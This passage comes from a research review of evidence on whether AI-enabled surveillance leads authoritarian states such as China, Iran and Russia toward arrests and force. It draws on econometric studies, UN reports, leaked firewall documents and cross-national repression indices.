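The AI reduced unrest when conditions favoured it but had almost no effect in an average quarter. When the weather did not favour unrest, places with more AI had slightly more of it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore evidence that facial recognition limits surges of unrest, but much weaker evidence that it lowers the total. The average may understate the effect, because officials buy AI where unrest is already a problem.

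Cameras made the AI more effective. In prefectures that had accumulated both, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cut the effect of weather on protest by more than half. Cameras alone had no effect, presumably because they record too much video for people to watch without software.

A placebo test makes it less likely that the result reflects competent local government. Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate was −0.04, about a fifth the size of the main estimate, and not statistically significant. Past unrest also did not change the effect of the weather, and adjusting for earlier police hiring left the main result nearly the same. Cities that bought police AI may still have tightened control in other ways at the same time, such as by recruiting informers, which these tests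 might not detect.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's power to coerce. They explicitly do not claim that China owes most of its stability to AI. Their data end in 2020, before the White Paper protests.

### Arrests in place of handouts

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance removes a government's reason to discourage protest through general benefits such as welfare. Xu divides a government's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A protest needs both groups. General benefits can keep the moderates at home without the government having to identify anyone. Arresting the radicals also prevents the protest, but only if the police can find them.

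Suppose a county of 500,000 people has 100 radicals, and a protest would cost its government 20 million yuan. Raising welfare by 20 yuan a person costs 10 million yuan and prevents the protest. Watching and detaining the radicals costs 1 million yuan, but the chance of a protest equals the share of radicals the police miss. If the police find 40 percent, the average cost of arrests and any protest is 13 million yuan, so welfare is cheaper. If they find 70 percent, the average falls to 7 million yuan. The county switches from welfare to arrests once the police can find more than 55 percent. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of false alarms, which would raise the threshold.

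The government could instead pay off the radicals individually. Xu thinks this seldom works, because radicals demand more and either side can break the deal once the danger has passed. Favours for a few people can also provoke protests from those left out.

To test the theory, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Chinese government began planning in 1998. Its first phase, finished in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and transport stations. Police also kept a list of people who might threaten stability. When someone on the list booked a ticket to take a complaint to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who could stop them. Software searched websites and forums for keywords and reported signs of trouble. The second phase, called the 3111 Initiative, added street cameras in three waves, completed in 2008,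 2010 and 2012.

Some counties got the system earlier than others, so Xu used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how spending and arrests changed in counties with a completed system and in counties without one. Counties are useful to study because their governments pay for both policing and welfare, and their leaders' careers depend on preventing unrest. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the system, and their spending and arrests did follow similar trends before it was completed.

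| Outcome | Phase | Change relative to counties without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | First | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending | First | 31 million yuan lower |
| Agriculture spending | First | 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | First | No clear change |
| Recorded political prisoners | Cameras | 0.08 to 0.10 more a year (average 0.13) |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4% lower |
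| School pupils, welfare centres | Cameras | No clear change |

The ranges come from two methods, one that tends to overstate the effect and one that tends to understate it. The security figures cover police, prosecutors and courts, but not the surveillance system, which the central government mostly funded. Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew, but more slowly than in the other counties.

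Xu also considered whether counties had run out of money after spending more on the police. The combined cuts to welfare, education and agriculture were about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase cannot account for all of them. Without the education figure, which is uncertain, the cuts were still about 40 percent larger. Xu notes that officials who save on public benefits can spend the money on large development projects that help their careers.

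The increase in arrests is proportionally large, but across the roughly 660 counties in the camera programme it amounts to only about 60 more recorded prisoners a year. The prisoner data come from a US congressional commission that relies on human rights groups, so many cases are probably missing. The increase remains when Xu leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, which make an unusually large number of political arrests.

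The evidence that benefits fell is weaker. Xu had no direct measure of agricultural spending for the camera phase and used harvests instead. Grain output was 4.7 percent lower in counties with cameras, but those counties may have been turning farmland into factories and housing, which would reduce harvests without any change in policy. Xu adjusted for farm and industrial output, but this only partly solves the problem. For the first phase, Xu treated a county as having a completed system if the police ministry had given its prefecture an award for the work. Prefectures that won awards may have had unusually ambitious police chiefs, who could have raised security spending anyway.

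Xu's findings are still the most direct evidence that better information about individuals can move a government from general benefits toward force. They are consistent with Dragu and Lupu's prediction that better technology increases preventive repression, and hard to reconcile with models in which making force easier to use changes nothing. But Xu did not measure protest, so the study cannot show whether the arrests kept order as well as the benefits would have.

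### Cameras, software and neighbourhood workers

A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, helps to explain why cameras alone had no effect in the facial recognition study. The paper compares the locations of 136,330 protests with those of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, in the most heavily watched places, and some of the protests may have moved a few streets away. A city's camera density had no reliable effect on its number of protests.

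Cities with facial recognition had noticeably fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The proposed explanation is that identification lets the police reach organisers before a protest grows. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the weather study and based on far more events.

Chinese cities still rely heavily on people to prevent protest. They divide neighbourhoods into small grids and pay workers to patrol them, visit residents and settle disputes. Workers who know a neighbourhood can reassure some residents and threaten others. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more of these workers, while additional cameras made no difference. Many neighbourhoods give each worker ten points a month and deduct up to five if the worker fails to stop a complaint from growing into collective action.

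Technology can also make grid workers more reliable. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who used 51,611 government contracts to study how cities monitor their staff. Grid workers carry phones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced this monitoring had significantly fewer protests afterwards. Zhang argues that monitoring staff is also cheaper than watching the whole population and more acceptable to the public.

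A government could therefore gain some of the benefits of AI by checking on its own workers, without reading anyone's messages, but it would still need those workers. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance to combining technology with the Communist Party's organisation, which other governments cannot get by buying cameras.

### Whether the effects last

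In Xu's data, the gap in arrests between counties with and without the camera programme had closed by 2017, about five years after the last wave. Xu could not tell whether this was because local police had already arrested most of the people they were looking for or because dissidents had learned to avoid detection.

The effect of surveillance on everyday compliance may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another. They argue that this effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and revise their estimate of the risk of breaking a rule. If so, studies of a system's first few years will overstate its long-term effect.

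Surveillance can also reduce support for a government. In survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, reported in Chen and Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), support fell when participants learned that the state was using surveillance for control. It fell most for intrusive measures such as phone monitoring, the measure closest to reading private messages. But officials usually describe surveillance differently. When Guo showed people a government message about cameras helping to care for children and the elderly, their support for expanding surveillance rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

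*The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital surveillance and in-person surveillance by informers both discouraged civic participation, but the evidence suggested that digital surveillance was less likely to reduce people's trust in one another or in the regime's legitimacy. Some respondents may have hidden their views, as in any survey about the Chinese government.

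### What the protest data miss

All of these results depend on counting protests in a country that censors news about them. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest*, a 2023 study of a Chinese-language Reddit forum, warns that protest data collected from Chinese platforms after the event are heavily skewed toward non-sensitive subjects. The study used censored articles and Reddit posts instead.

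Beraja and colleagues counted unrest from news reports, and they cite research suggesting that censors generally do not target news of local unrest. King and colleagues found that censors did remove social media posts about collective action, but censors may have treated news reports differently. Beraja and colleagues also compared their counts with those from sources such as Radio Free Asia and found similar levels.

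Censorship could distort the main result. If prefectures with more police AI also hid a quarter of their unrest from reporters, the effect of weather on recorded unrest would be a quarter smaller there, even if just as many people were on the streets. However, Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, because a censor would presumably hide protests more often than mild demands.

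News reports also appear to miss many small protests. The 2026 conference paper's dataset has almost 15 times as many protests as the facial recognition study's has unrest events of all kinds, though the two may cover different years and define events differently. Purchases and police responses may also be easier to link to large, well-publicised events than to a dozen workers asking for unpaid wages.

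### Text monitoring

None of these studies isolates the effect of software that analyses messages. The Golden Shield Project included keyword searches of websites, but Xu could not separate their effect from that of the project's databases and identity checks. Chinese governments have bought message-analysis software for years. ChinaFile examined some 3,100 procurement notices and related documents from 2007 to 2020 for public opinion monitoring. Researchers could compare purchases like these with later unrest, as Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition, but no published study seems to have done so.

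Facial recognition is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI text analysis. Cameras record people who have already gathered, whereas messages can reveal a plan days earlier, which should make text more useful for preventing protest. But people who know the police read their messages can stop writing about their plans, while it is much harder to cross a city without showing a face. Systems that analyse grid workers' reports partly avoid this problem, because residents do not control what the workers write about them. Many of the warning systems that Chinese institutions have pursued since the start of 2025 draw on these reports, according to China Media Project.

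## Surveillance in Iran, Russia and states that import it

Surveillance in China works partly because the Communist Party can also rely on neighbourhood workers and obedient internet companies. Few other authoritarian governments have both, and many buy or copy the monitoring tools they use. Iran, Russia and some Asian and African states have done so, and their experience can help show whether the tools change how a government rules or mainly help it do what it was already doing.

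### Iran's dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in custody after the morality police arrested her for allegedly breaking this rule. Protests spread across the country. The UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Mai Sato, reports in *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that the state's use of force killed at least 551 people. Many women then stopped covering their hair in public, and the government expanded its use of technology to enforce the rule.

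The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes how people vetted by the state in Iran use a phone app called Nazer to report women they see with their hair uncovered in cars, on public transport or in the street. The app immediately texts the registered owner of a reported car, warning that the police will impound it if the owner ignores the message. In May 2025 one woman received a text saying that this was her fifth offence and that she had 48 hours to arrange for her car to be held in a police car park for two weeks. In Isfahan, several agencies reportedly combined cameras with contactless card readers and devices that imitate phone masts. Tehran planned to install 15,000 more cameras by March 2026.

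This system links a car, a face or a phone to a name in a database, often after someone makes a report. It does not analyse what anyone writes. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes a more automatic system, in which AI recognises uncovered women and the system fines them, blocks their bank accounts and summons them to court without police involvement. The UN investigators' evidence suggests the system is cruder. Some women received warnings while they were at home and had not been out. Other messages told male relatives that a woman "assigned" to them had been seen uncovered, without giving a time, a place or any evidence.

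Guriev and Treisman's reasoning about detection implies that a state able to catch nearly every offence could deter people with mild penalties. Iran tried something close to this with its headscarf rules. Officials in Isfahan province counted more than 97,500 public warnings during the 2025 New Year holiday alone, but many women kept going out with their hair uncovered. The penalties may have been too mild or the warnings too unreliable. An offence this common is also hard to punish seriously, because impounding tens of thousands of cars is much harder than sending that many texts.

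The government therefore continued to rely on people. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced plans to activate 80,000 "trained personnel" as volunteer enforcers. Between late June and early September, the authorities closed more than 50 cafés, restaurants, shops and wedding halls for serving uncovered women. Closures make business owners enforce the dress code, much as Chinese law makes platforms police their users. A harsher dress-code law was due to take effect in December 2024, but the president had not signed it when the investigators finished their report in early 2026.

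### The uprising of January 2026

Protests over economic hardship began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Killings rose sharply soon afterwards, as millions of people took to the streets. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to act "without any restraint". Sato received evidence that these forces used rifles, shotguns and machine guns mounted on vehicles.

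The exact death toll is unknown, and the highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest. The government's count includes members of the security forces, and The New Arab reports that the government published 2,986 names. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) called the official figure unreliable and gave a slightly higher one, which it considered well below the true number. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) keeps a running count of cases it has verified. The two highest figures are harder to check. One comes from a surgeon in France with contacts in Iranian hospitals, who spoke to Euronews (2026), and the other from documents that the broadcaster Iran International says it reviewed.

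| Source | Deaths | Period or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Official total, including 690 people it called terrorists |
| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Documented by late January |
| HRANA | 7,015 confirmed, 11,744 more under review | Mid-February |
| Surgeon quoted by Euronews | At least 22,000 | Bodies recorded in forensic facilities |
| Iran International | More than 36,500 | 8 and 9 January only |

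HRANA's confirmed cases give the best minimum for the toll, since it checks each one. If it confirmed every case under review, its total would be about 18,800. Anastasopoulos and Lian's statement that the toll may have passed 30,000 therefore depends on the less verifiable reports. The UN investigators could not give a precise total because Iran refused them access. Their later report, summarised in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), concluded that security forces killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children.

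Even by the lower counts, monitoring had not replaced force. HRANA's confirmed deaths include 6,508 protesters, about twelve times the 551 deaths Sato gives for 2022, although the government expanded its surveillance in the years between. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, not technology.

That is right about January. But the government had used its cameras and Nazer to enforce a dress code, while the uprising began over the economy, so their failure is weak evidence about what AI that read everyone's messages could have done. Nobody can count the smaller protests that surveillance may have stopped earlier, either. The killings may not have secured the regime for long, but nobody can know how stable the rule of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would have been, because US and Israeli airstrikes killed him at the end of February.

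The shutdown is better evidence about message monitoring, because a government that could pick out the organisers' messages would have little reason to silence the whole country. Cutting the network also deprived the state of messages to read. To get around this problem, Iran has spent more than a decade building its National Information Network, which can keep domestic services running without the global internet. Phone users must also register their SIM cards, so the state can keep watching people while they are cut off from the global internet. In January, however, the shutdown also disrupted much domestic communication.

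The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks. Small and medium-sized businesses that depended on online platforms reported losing as much as 80 to 90 percent of their revenue. The government then allowed access only to selected platforms, and in some institutions people had to register or pass a security check to use international services. Sato sees this as a shift from occasional shutdowns to permanent, conditional access. Registration would make it easier to link online activity to individuals, so the uprising may have brought Iran closer to full control than the dress-code technology did.

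After the killings, the authorities searched for people who had taken part in the protests. Security forces searched phones at street checks and seized lists of hospital patients, and the interior ministry asked hospitals for information on the injured. Intelligence agencies had reportedly already collected follower lists from social media in bulk. Security forces detained tens of thousands of people, and by mid-February prosecutors had received more than 10,500 cases. Most of this was ordinary police work, but AI could greatly help the authorities sort through thousands of seized phones. That would add to the violence by letting the state punish protesters whom its soldiers had missed.

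### Russia's turn to open repression

When Guriev and Treisman applied their criteria for an informational autocrat, Vladimir Putin met them. By 2021 Russia was already changing. A court had jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the authorities were dismantling his organisations. The change became unmistakable after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within weeks, parliament had made "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison, police had detained thousands of antiwar protesters, and the government had blocked Facebook and Instagram.

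Cheap machine reading cannot explain Putin's turn away from persuasion, because large language models came into wide use only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The ability to intercept messages was not new either. The security service, the FSB, has had an interception system called SORM since the mid-1990s. According to The Insider, it records calls, texts and browsing history and stores the data for years. The FSB did not have enough people to read everything it collected, but Putin had SORM for two decades while relying mostly on persuasion, which shows that access to messages does not by itself make a ruler abandon persuasion.

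Facial recognition came before LLMs and is a more plausible cause. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the ride on Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the metro, apparently after its cameras recognised him, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. The content analysis needed no AI, because the post was public and showed his face.

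Glukhin took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that such facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. Russia had left the European human rights convention in September 2022. The court could still judge the case because Glukhin had filed it before then, but the ruling matters more as a precedent for the remaining member states than as a limit on Russia.

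After the invasion, Moscow police also used the metro cameras to detain known activists before planned protests. Facial recognition is best suited to this kind of preventive repression, where the targets are already on a list. It probably made Russia's crackdown cheaper and more precise. But the cameras were working before the invasion, and repression rose most sharply after it. The war gave the government much more to hide, including casualties and the effects of sanctions, which made it harder to persuade people that the country was doing well. This fits Gehlbach and colleagues' model, which they had already applied to Russia in 2021, and in which governments repress more when persuasion becomes harder. The war also gave Putin a reason to punish speech that the government had previously tolerated.

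Cheaper tools could still have affected how far the repression went. One way to check is to compare detentions in Moscow with those in cities that had few such cameras, before and after the invasion. If the cameras mattered, arrests away from the protests should have risen more in Moscow than in those cities.

### Russian monitoring in 2026

Russian security agencies want more AI than they have. According to The Insider, the digital ministry is building a national video platform at an estimated cost of 2 billion roubles ($24.2 million), but by May 2026 only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million cameras, or about a million, were connected to AI. The budget comes to about $1.60 for each of the 15 million cameras, which could hardly pay for connecting them all and running the software.

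The FSB tried to automate political monitoring and failed. The department responsible for "protecting the constitutional order" hired Mikord, a company in Kazan, to build a system called Pauk ("Spider"). An AI agent would collect Russian and foreign news on an ordinary network and combine it with FSB files on a closed one. The system would then identify activists and opposition figures and forecast protests. The project stopped because Mikord could not build a stable service that worked across both networks. Duty officers still write daily summaries using older collection tools.

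Summarising the news was probably the easy part of this project, since any good language model can do it. Connecting the model to secret files without exposing them was harder. The calculations of what it costs to read a billion messages leave out this work, which depends on competent contractors. The Insider reports that Mikord had won large state contracts through its ties to former senior officials.

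Filtering also uses less AI than some reports suggest. Technical experts told The Insider that the equipment used by Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, lacks the computing power to run complex models on live internet traffic. The regulator can analyse records afterwards to list suspicious domains for blocking. The Insider reports that software now transcribes phone calls in real time. This is the strongest sign that AI has changed Russian monitoring of communications, because calls were once among the most laborious to check.

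Encrypted messages remain hard for governments to read, and Russia has responded largely by moving people to other apps. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. From September it required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger. Cheap AI analysis gives governments a stronger reason to do this because it makes the messages they gain access to worth collecting.

Belarus and Turkey have used similar tools after protests. According to The Insider, Belarus searched photographs and video of the 2020 and 2021 protests with software that can identify partly covered faces, and has jailed people years after they marched. It also has scripts that collect messages, reactions and comments from Telegram and compare them with databases of people. Belarus had already crushed the protests by force before these searches, but the software meant that people who weren't arrested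 on the day could no longer assume they were safe. In Turkey, security services matched street footage with social media profiles after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. The Insider credits this with helping them detain about 2,000 people, though police also make many arrests at protests without any software.

### The Chinese filter for sale

Iran and Russia have some ability to build their own surveillance systems, while smaller states can buy them from abroad. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked from companies behind China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The files included records of foreign sales by Geedge Networks, a company with close ties to the firewall's designers. DomainTools' *A Deep Dive into China's 500GB+ Censorship Data Breach* lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the foreign users, alongside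 Chinese regions such as Xinjiang and Fujian.

DomainTools mostly describes the firewall inside China, and exported versions may do less. The equipment sits in telecom companies' networks and inspects passing data. It usually cannot read an encrypted connection, but the start of the connection often reveals which site the user wants. The timing and structure of the data can also show that someone is using software to get around blocking. The system can then cut the connection, redirect it or silently drop the data. Operators monitor this on web dashboards, where they can view individual users' sessions, change the filters and add banned keywords.

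This is network blocking rather than content analysis. It can show that a subscriber visited a banned site or tried to hide their traffic, but not what they wrote in an encrypted chat.

People make many of the decisions even in China. Engineers test new circumvention tools in laboratories and work out how to recognise them. Central staff write rules, which regional operators apply. Some controls run automatically, but in the leaked logs foreign addresses kept unfiltered connections open for long periods, possibly because new rules reached some regions late. Developers of circumvention tools can now study the leaked rules, but engineers can write new ones, so DomainTools's view that the leak made much of the detection technology obsolete seems too strong. A foreign buyer would have to wait for its supplier to write new rules.

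A buyer such as Pakistan or Ethiopia gets research that would take years to reproduce, without training an equivalent group of engineers. DomainTools links the firewall to engineers at state telecom companies, security firms, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Russia exports expertise too. The Insider reports that Russia helped the Iranian phone company Ariantel work toward an Iranian version of SORM, and that Russian facial recognition software has appeared in Iran.

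Most of the remaining costs lie outside the software:

| Task | What a supplier can provide | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Cameras and traffic inspection equipment | Cooperation from phone companies, and access to encrypted apps |
| Recognising targets | Trained software and detection rules | Local languages, slang and lists of wanted people |
| Deciding | Dashboards and alerts | Officials who choose what to block and whom to pursue |
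| Acting | Automatic blocking | Police, courts and prisons |
| Keeping it running | Updates and repairs | Money, local technicians and a reliable supplier |

The fourth row matters most for a government with a weak police force. Such a government can block a website across the country within minutes but may be unable to find a protester in a distant town. Myanmar's army, by contrast, seized power in a coup in 2021 and shot protesters in the months that followed. Internet filtering helps a government like this isolate its opponents, but the army had already chosen force.

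### Cameras in African cities

Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which Bencherif summarises in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*. Nigeria accounted for more than $470 million. The systems combine cameras, number-plate readers, facial recognition and control rooms. Chinese companies and banks supply or finance much of the equipment, and the loans let governments spread the cost over years.

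Reading text is only a small part of the cost of surveillance, judging by these sums. At the price assumed earlier, Nigeria's $470 million would pay for an LLM to read a billion messages a day for more than 40 years. But the Nigerian government does not hold those messages. Most Nigerians chat on WhatsApp, an encrypted service run by an American company, while the Chinese state can demand that Tencent monitor WeChat. Cheap analysis is therefore worth much less to a government that does not control the platforms its citizens use, and open-weight models do not give it access to their messages.

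The governments say that the cameras fight crime. The researchers found little evidence of this, and found that cameras cluster where opposition parties organise and where protests have happened. Bencherif takes this as proof of political targeting. The pattern is suspicious, but parties and protesters also gather in busy city centres, where police concerned only with theft would put cameras too. Stronger evidence would be cameras in quiet opposition districts and none in similar districts that support the government.

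Bencherif also expects these systems to work like Bentham's panopticon, with little need for punishment. The essay cites research by CIPESA, an African internet policy group, which describes people speaking out and assembling less in fourteen countries where surveillance had grown without legal safeguards. Arrests, restrictive laws or violence could explain some of that decline, since they often increase alongside surveillance. Iranian women's continued defiance is also a reason to doubt that cameras alone are enough to make people comply.

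Bencherif notes that many African states had collected phone, tax and bank records for decades and used them with little legal restraint. AI lets officials search these records in seconds, so it could change how states use them even if officials never read a private message. Researchers could test whether it has by comparing arrests and protests in each city before and after its system began working, as Xu did for Chinese counties.

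## What cross-national data show

If cheap monitoring moves governments from persuasion to force, cross-national data should eventually show more arrests and torture in countries where governments can read more of what people write. Data from several research projects that track censorship, surveillance and political violence around the world suggest that online and physical repression tend to rise together, and that political violence by authoritarian rulers fell for decades before repression worsened again in many countries. But most of the data predate LLMs, and none record what it costs a government to read messages.

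### How researchers measure repression

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks scholars and other specialists to rate political conditions in 202 countries and territories. The Digital Society Project uses V-Dem's methods to rate online politics, including how far each government filters the internet, censors social media and monitors posts on it. V-Dem tries to get at least five experts to answer each question. The experts also rate invented examples, which helps V-Dem estimate how strict each expert is and adjust the scores.

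China scored 0.5 for internet filtering in 2021 on a scale from 0 (the most filtering) to 4, while Russia and India each scored about 2. Expert ratings like these cover things no government publishes, but experts can only rate what becomes visible. They will hear about a blocked website or an arrest over a post, but may never hear about software that reads private chats unless the government acts on what it finds.

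Freedom House, a US nonprofit, scores countries' internet freedom from 0 to 100 in its annual *Freedom on the Net*. According to its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, the score is the sum of points from 21 questions. The question about state surveillance online is worth 6 points, and the use of AI is one of nine things researchers consider when they award them, so a government could automate all of its monitoring and barely change the country's score.

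Governments also lose points for shutting down the internet. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that Iran had the largest decline in score in the year to May 2026, when it cut most people off for about 88 days during the war. That decline is weak evidence of whether Iran became better at reading messages.

Vesteinsson finds that internet freedom worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8. A year earlier, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, found that it had worsened in 28 of 72 countries and improved in 17. The share that worsened is similar, at 42 and 39 percent, but Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries between the two editions. A comparison over time should use only the 38 countries that appear in both. Budget constraints also led Freedom House to have its own staff score countries for the 2025 edition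 instead of commissioning outside researchers.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, compiles two other indexes. The first, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026), combines eight of the Digital Society Project's ratings for 2004 to 2024 into one score. Some of the ratings cover monitoring, censorship and arrests, and others cover false information that governments and parties spread at home. A government that spread fewer false stories and arrested more people could therefore keep the same score, even though it had moved from influence operations toward control. The separate ratings would be more useful for detecting that change.

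Feldstein's other index records which governments have AI surveillance. The latest edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), lists 97 of 179 countries, up from 75 of 176 in 2019. Some of the increase may reflect better searching, since the index relies on public sources. Public facial recognition was the most common kind, in 78 countries, while only 38 used software to monitor social media.

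Feldstein's index counts a country with one small facial recognition system among its 97 countries, just as it counts China. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, criticised the 2019 edition in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* for misjudging how much more AI surveillance China uses than Western democracies, and Feldstein revised parts of it in response. The index also includes lawful uses. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) classed 52 of the 97 countries as democracies, so having the technology evidently does not make a government authoritarian.

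### Whether rulers became less violent

The best evidence that authoritarian rulers moved away from violence comes from Guriev and Treisman, who used more than 950 sources to estimate political killings and prisoners under each ruler. They covered rulers who first took power after 1945 and governed a nondemocracy for at least five consecutive years, with data up to 2015. Their count of killings includes unarmed protesters shot by the police and political prisoners who died in custody, but not deaths in fighting between two armed sides. For prisoners, they used the year in which each ruler held the most political prisoners.

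| Share of rulers who | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| Held more than 1,000 political prisoners at the peak | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| Held more than 100 political prisoners at the peak | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The latest group contains only 32 rulers, so 28 percent is nine people, but the decline still looks real. Human rights groups and journalists report more abuses than they used to, which should make recent rulers look worse. Among rulers who had left office after ten years or less, and whose terms did not overlap with a civil war, the share with more than ten killings a year fell from 61 percent for the 1970s group to 17 percent for the 2000s group, so older rulers did not look more violent only because they had longer to commit atrocities.

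The record leaves out some important recent repression. Xi Jinping took power in 2012 and had not ruled for five years by 2015, so the record excludes him and the mass internment of Uyghurs. Grouping rulers by when they took power could also hide a new rise in violence. Ali Khamenei became Iran's Supreme Leader in 1989, so an updated record would presumably count the killings of January 2026 in the 1980s group.

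More recent data suggest that the improvement has stalled and, in many countries, reversed. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that political torture had become substantially worse in 33 countries since 2015. Torture appeared for the first time among the 20 indicators that worsened in the most countries. Government censorship of the media had worsened in 44 countries and media self-censorship in 39. BTI's *Repression meets resistance*, which draws on a separate index by Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, reports that repression under authoritarian rule has kept rising over the past twenty years. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) lists violence against peaceful protesters among the causes of that decline.

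None of these sources repeats Guriev and Treisman's count. V-Dem's 33 countries may not all be autocracies. V-Dem's rating of political killings, the closest match to Guriev and Treisman's main measure, is also not among the 20 indicators that worsened in the most countries. Torture is easier to hide than killing protesters in the street, so a rise in torture without an equally widespread rise in killings would be consistent with rulers still wanting to look respectable.

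Some rulers have stopped trying to look democratic. Nord and colleagues count 35 closed autocracies in 2025, up from 22 in 2019. Closed autocracies do not hold multiparty elections for the leadership, while informational autocracies usually do. But Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger became closed autocracies after military coups, which do not require software that reads messages. Much of the decline that V-Dem measures between 2015 and 2025 also came before governments could use LLMs, so cheap AI content analysis cannot have started it.

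### Whether digital repression replaces violence

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tests whether governments that use more digital repression use less violence. It gives reasons to expect either result. Digital repression could substitute for violence, because a government that stops protests early may not need to shoot anyone. It could also complement violence by helping a government identify opponents, whom it could then torture or kill without provoking the anger that indiscriminate violence causes.

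One index combines six of the Digital Society Project's ratings: censorship, monitoring and shutdowns of social media, filtering and shutdowns of the internet, and state-controlled alternatives to social media. These ratings are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate the effect of monitoring from that of shutdowns. The index also measures how much a government interferes more than how skilfully it does so. For example, China's average score from 2000 to 2017 was lower than South Sudan's.

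The study covered autocracies from 2001 to 2017. Frantz and colleagues compared protest and regime survival in each year with digital repression in the previous year, because the experts who scored repression knew how each year had ended. After protesters overthrew Tunisia's ruler in January 2011, for example, experts gave the country a much lower digital repression score for that year. A comparison within the same year could have wrongly suggested that low repression led to the protests. The researchers also adjusted for each government's technical capacity and for general trends over time.

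The table shows what they found when digital repression was one unit higher, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one protest of 50 or more people in a year (normally 58%) | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |
| Amount of protest | 6% to 10% lower |
| Chance that the regime collapses in a year (normally 3.7%), comparing different regimes | 1.3 percentage points lower |
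| Chance of collapse, comparing the same regime over time | No clear difference |

The effect on protest is modest, but Frantz and colleagues found it by following the same regimes over time, so lasting differences between countries cannot explain it. The evidence on survival is much weaker. The result from comparing different regimes disappeared when the researchers used other standard statistical methods. Only 41 regimes in the sample collapsed, which is too few to detect a small effect reliably.

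The study measured violence with V-Dem's ratings of torture and political killings, and compared year-to-year changes in violence and digital repression. Violence tended to increase when digital repression did. Past digital repression also helped to predict violence, but past violence did not help to predict digital repression. The study concluded that digital repression complements violence rather than replacing it. It cites research by the political scientist Anita Gohdes on Syria, where the government targeted its violence more precisely when it could monitor the internet and used more indiscriminate violence when it could not.

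This is evidence against the idea that digital control makes rulers gentler, but it has two weaknesses. V-Dem's experts rate both digital repression and violence, so a widely reported crackdown could lead them to rate a government worse on both. Frantz and colleagues also say their result covers imprisonment, but the violence index measures only torture and killings. The study therefore did not directly measure arrests, which cheap reading of messages would most plausibly increase.

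The finding is compatible with Guriev and Treisman's, even though digital repression became more common in the same decades in which new rulers used less violence. A government in a crisis may use every tool it has, so that shutdowns and torture rise in the same year, even as rulers rely less on killing over several decades. Comparing one year with the next would miss such a slow change.

### What later studies add

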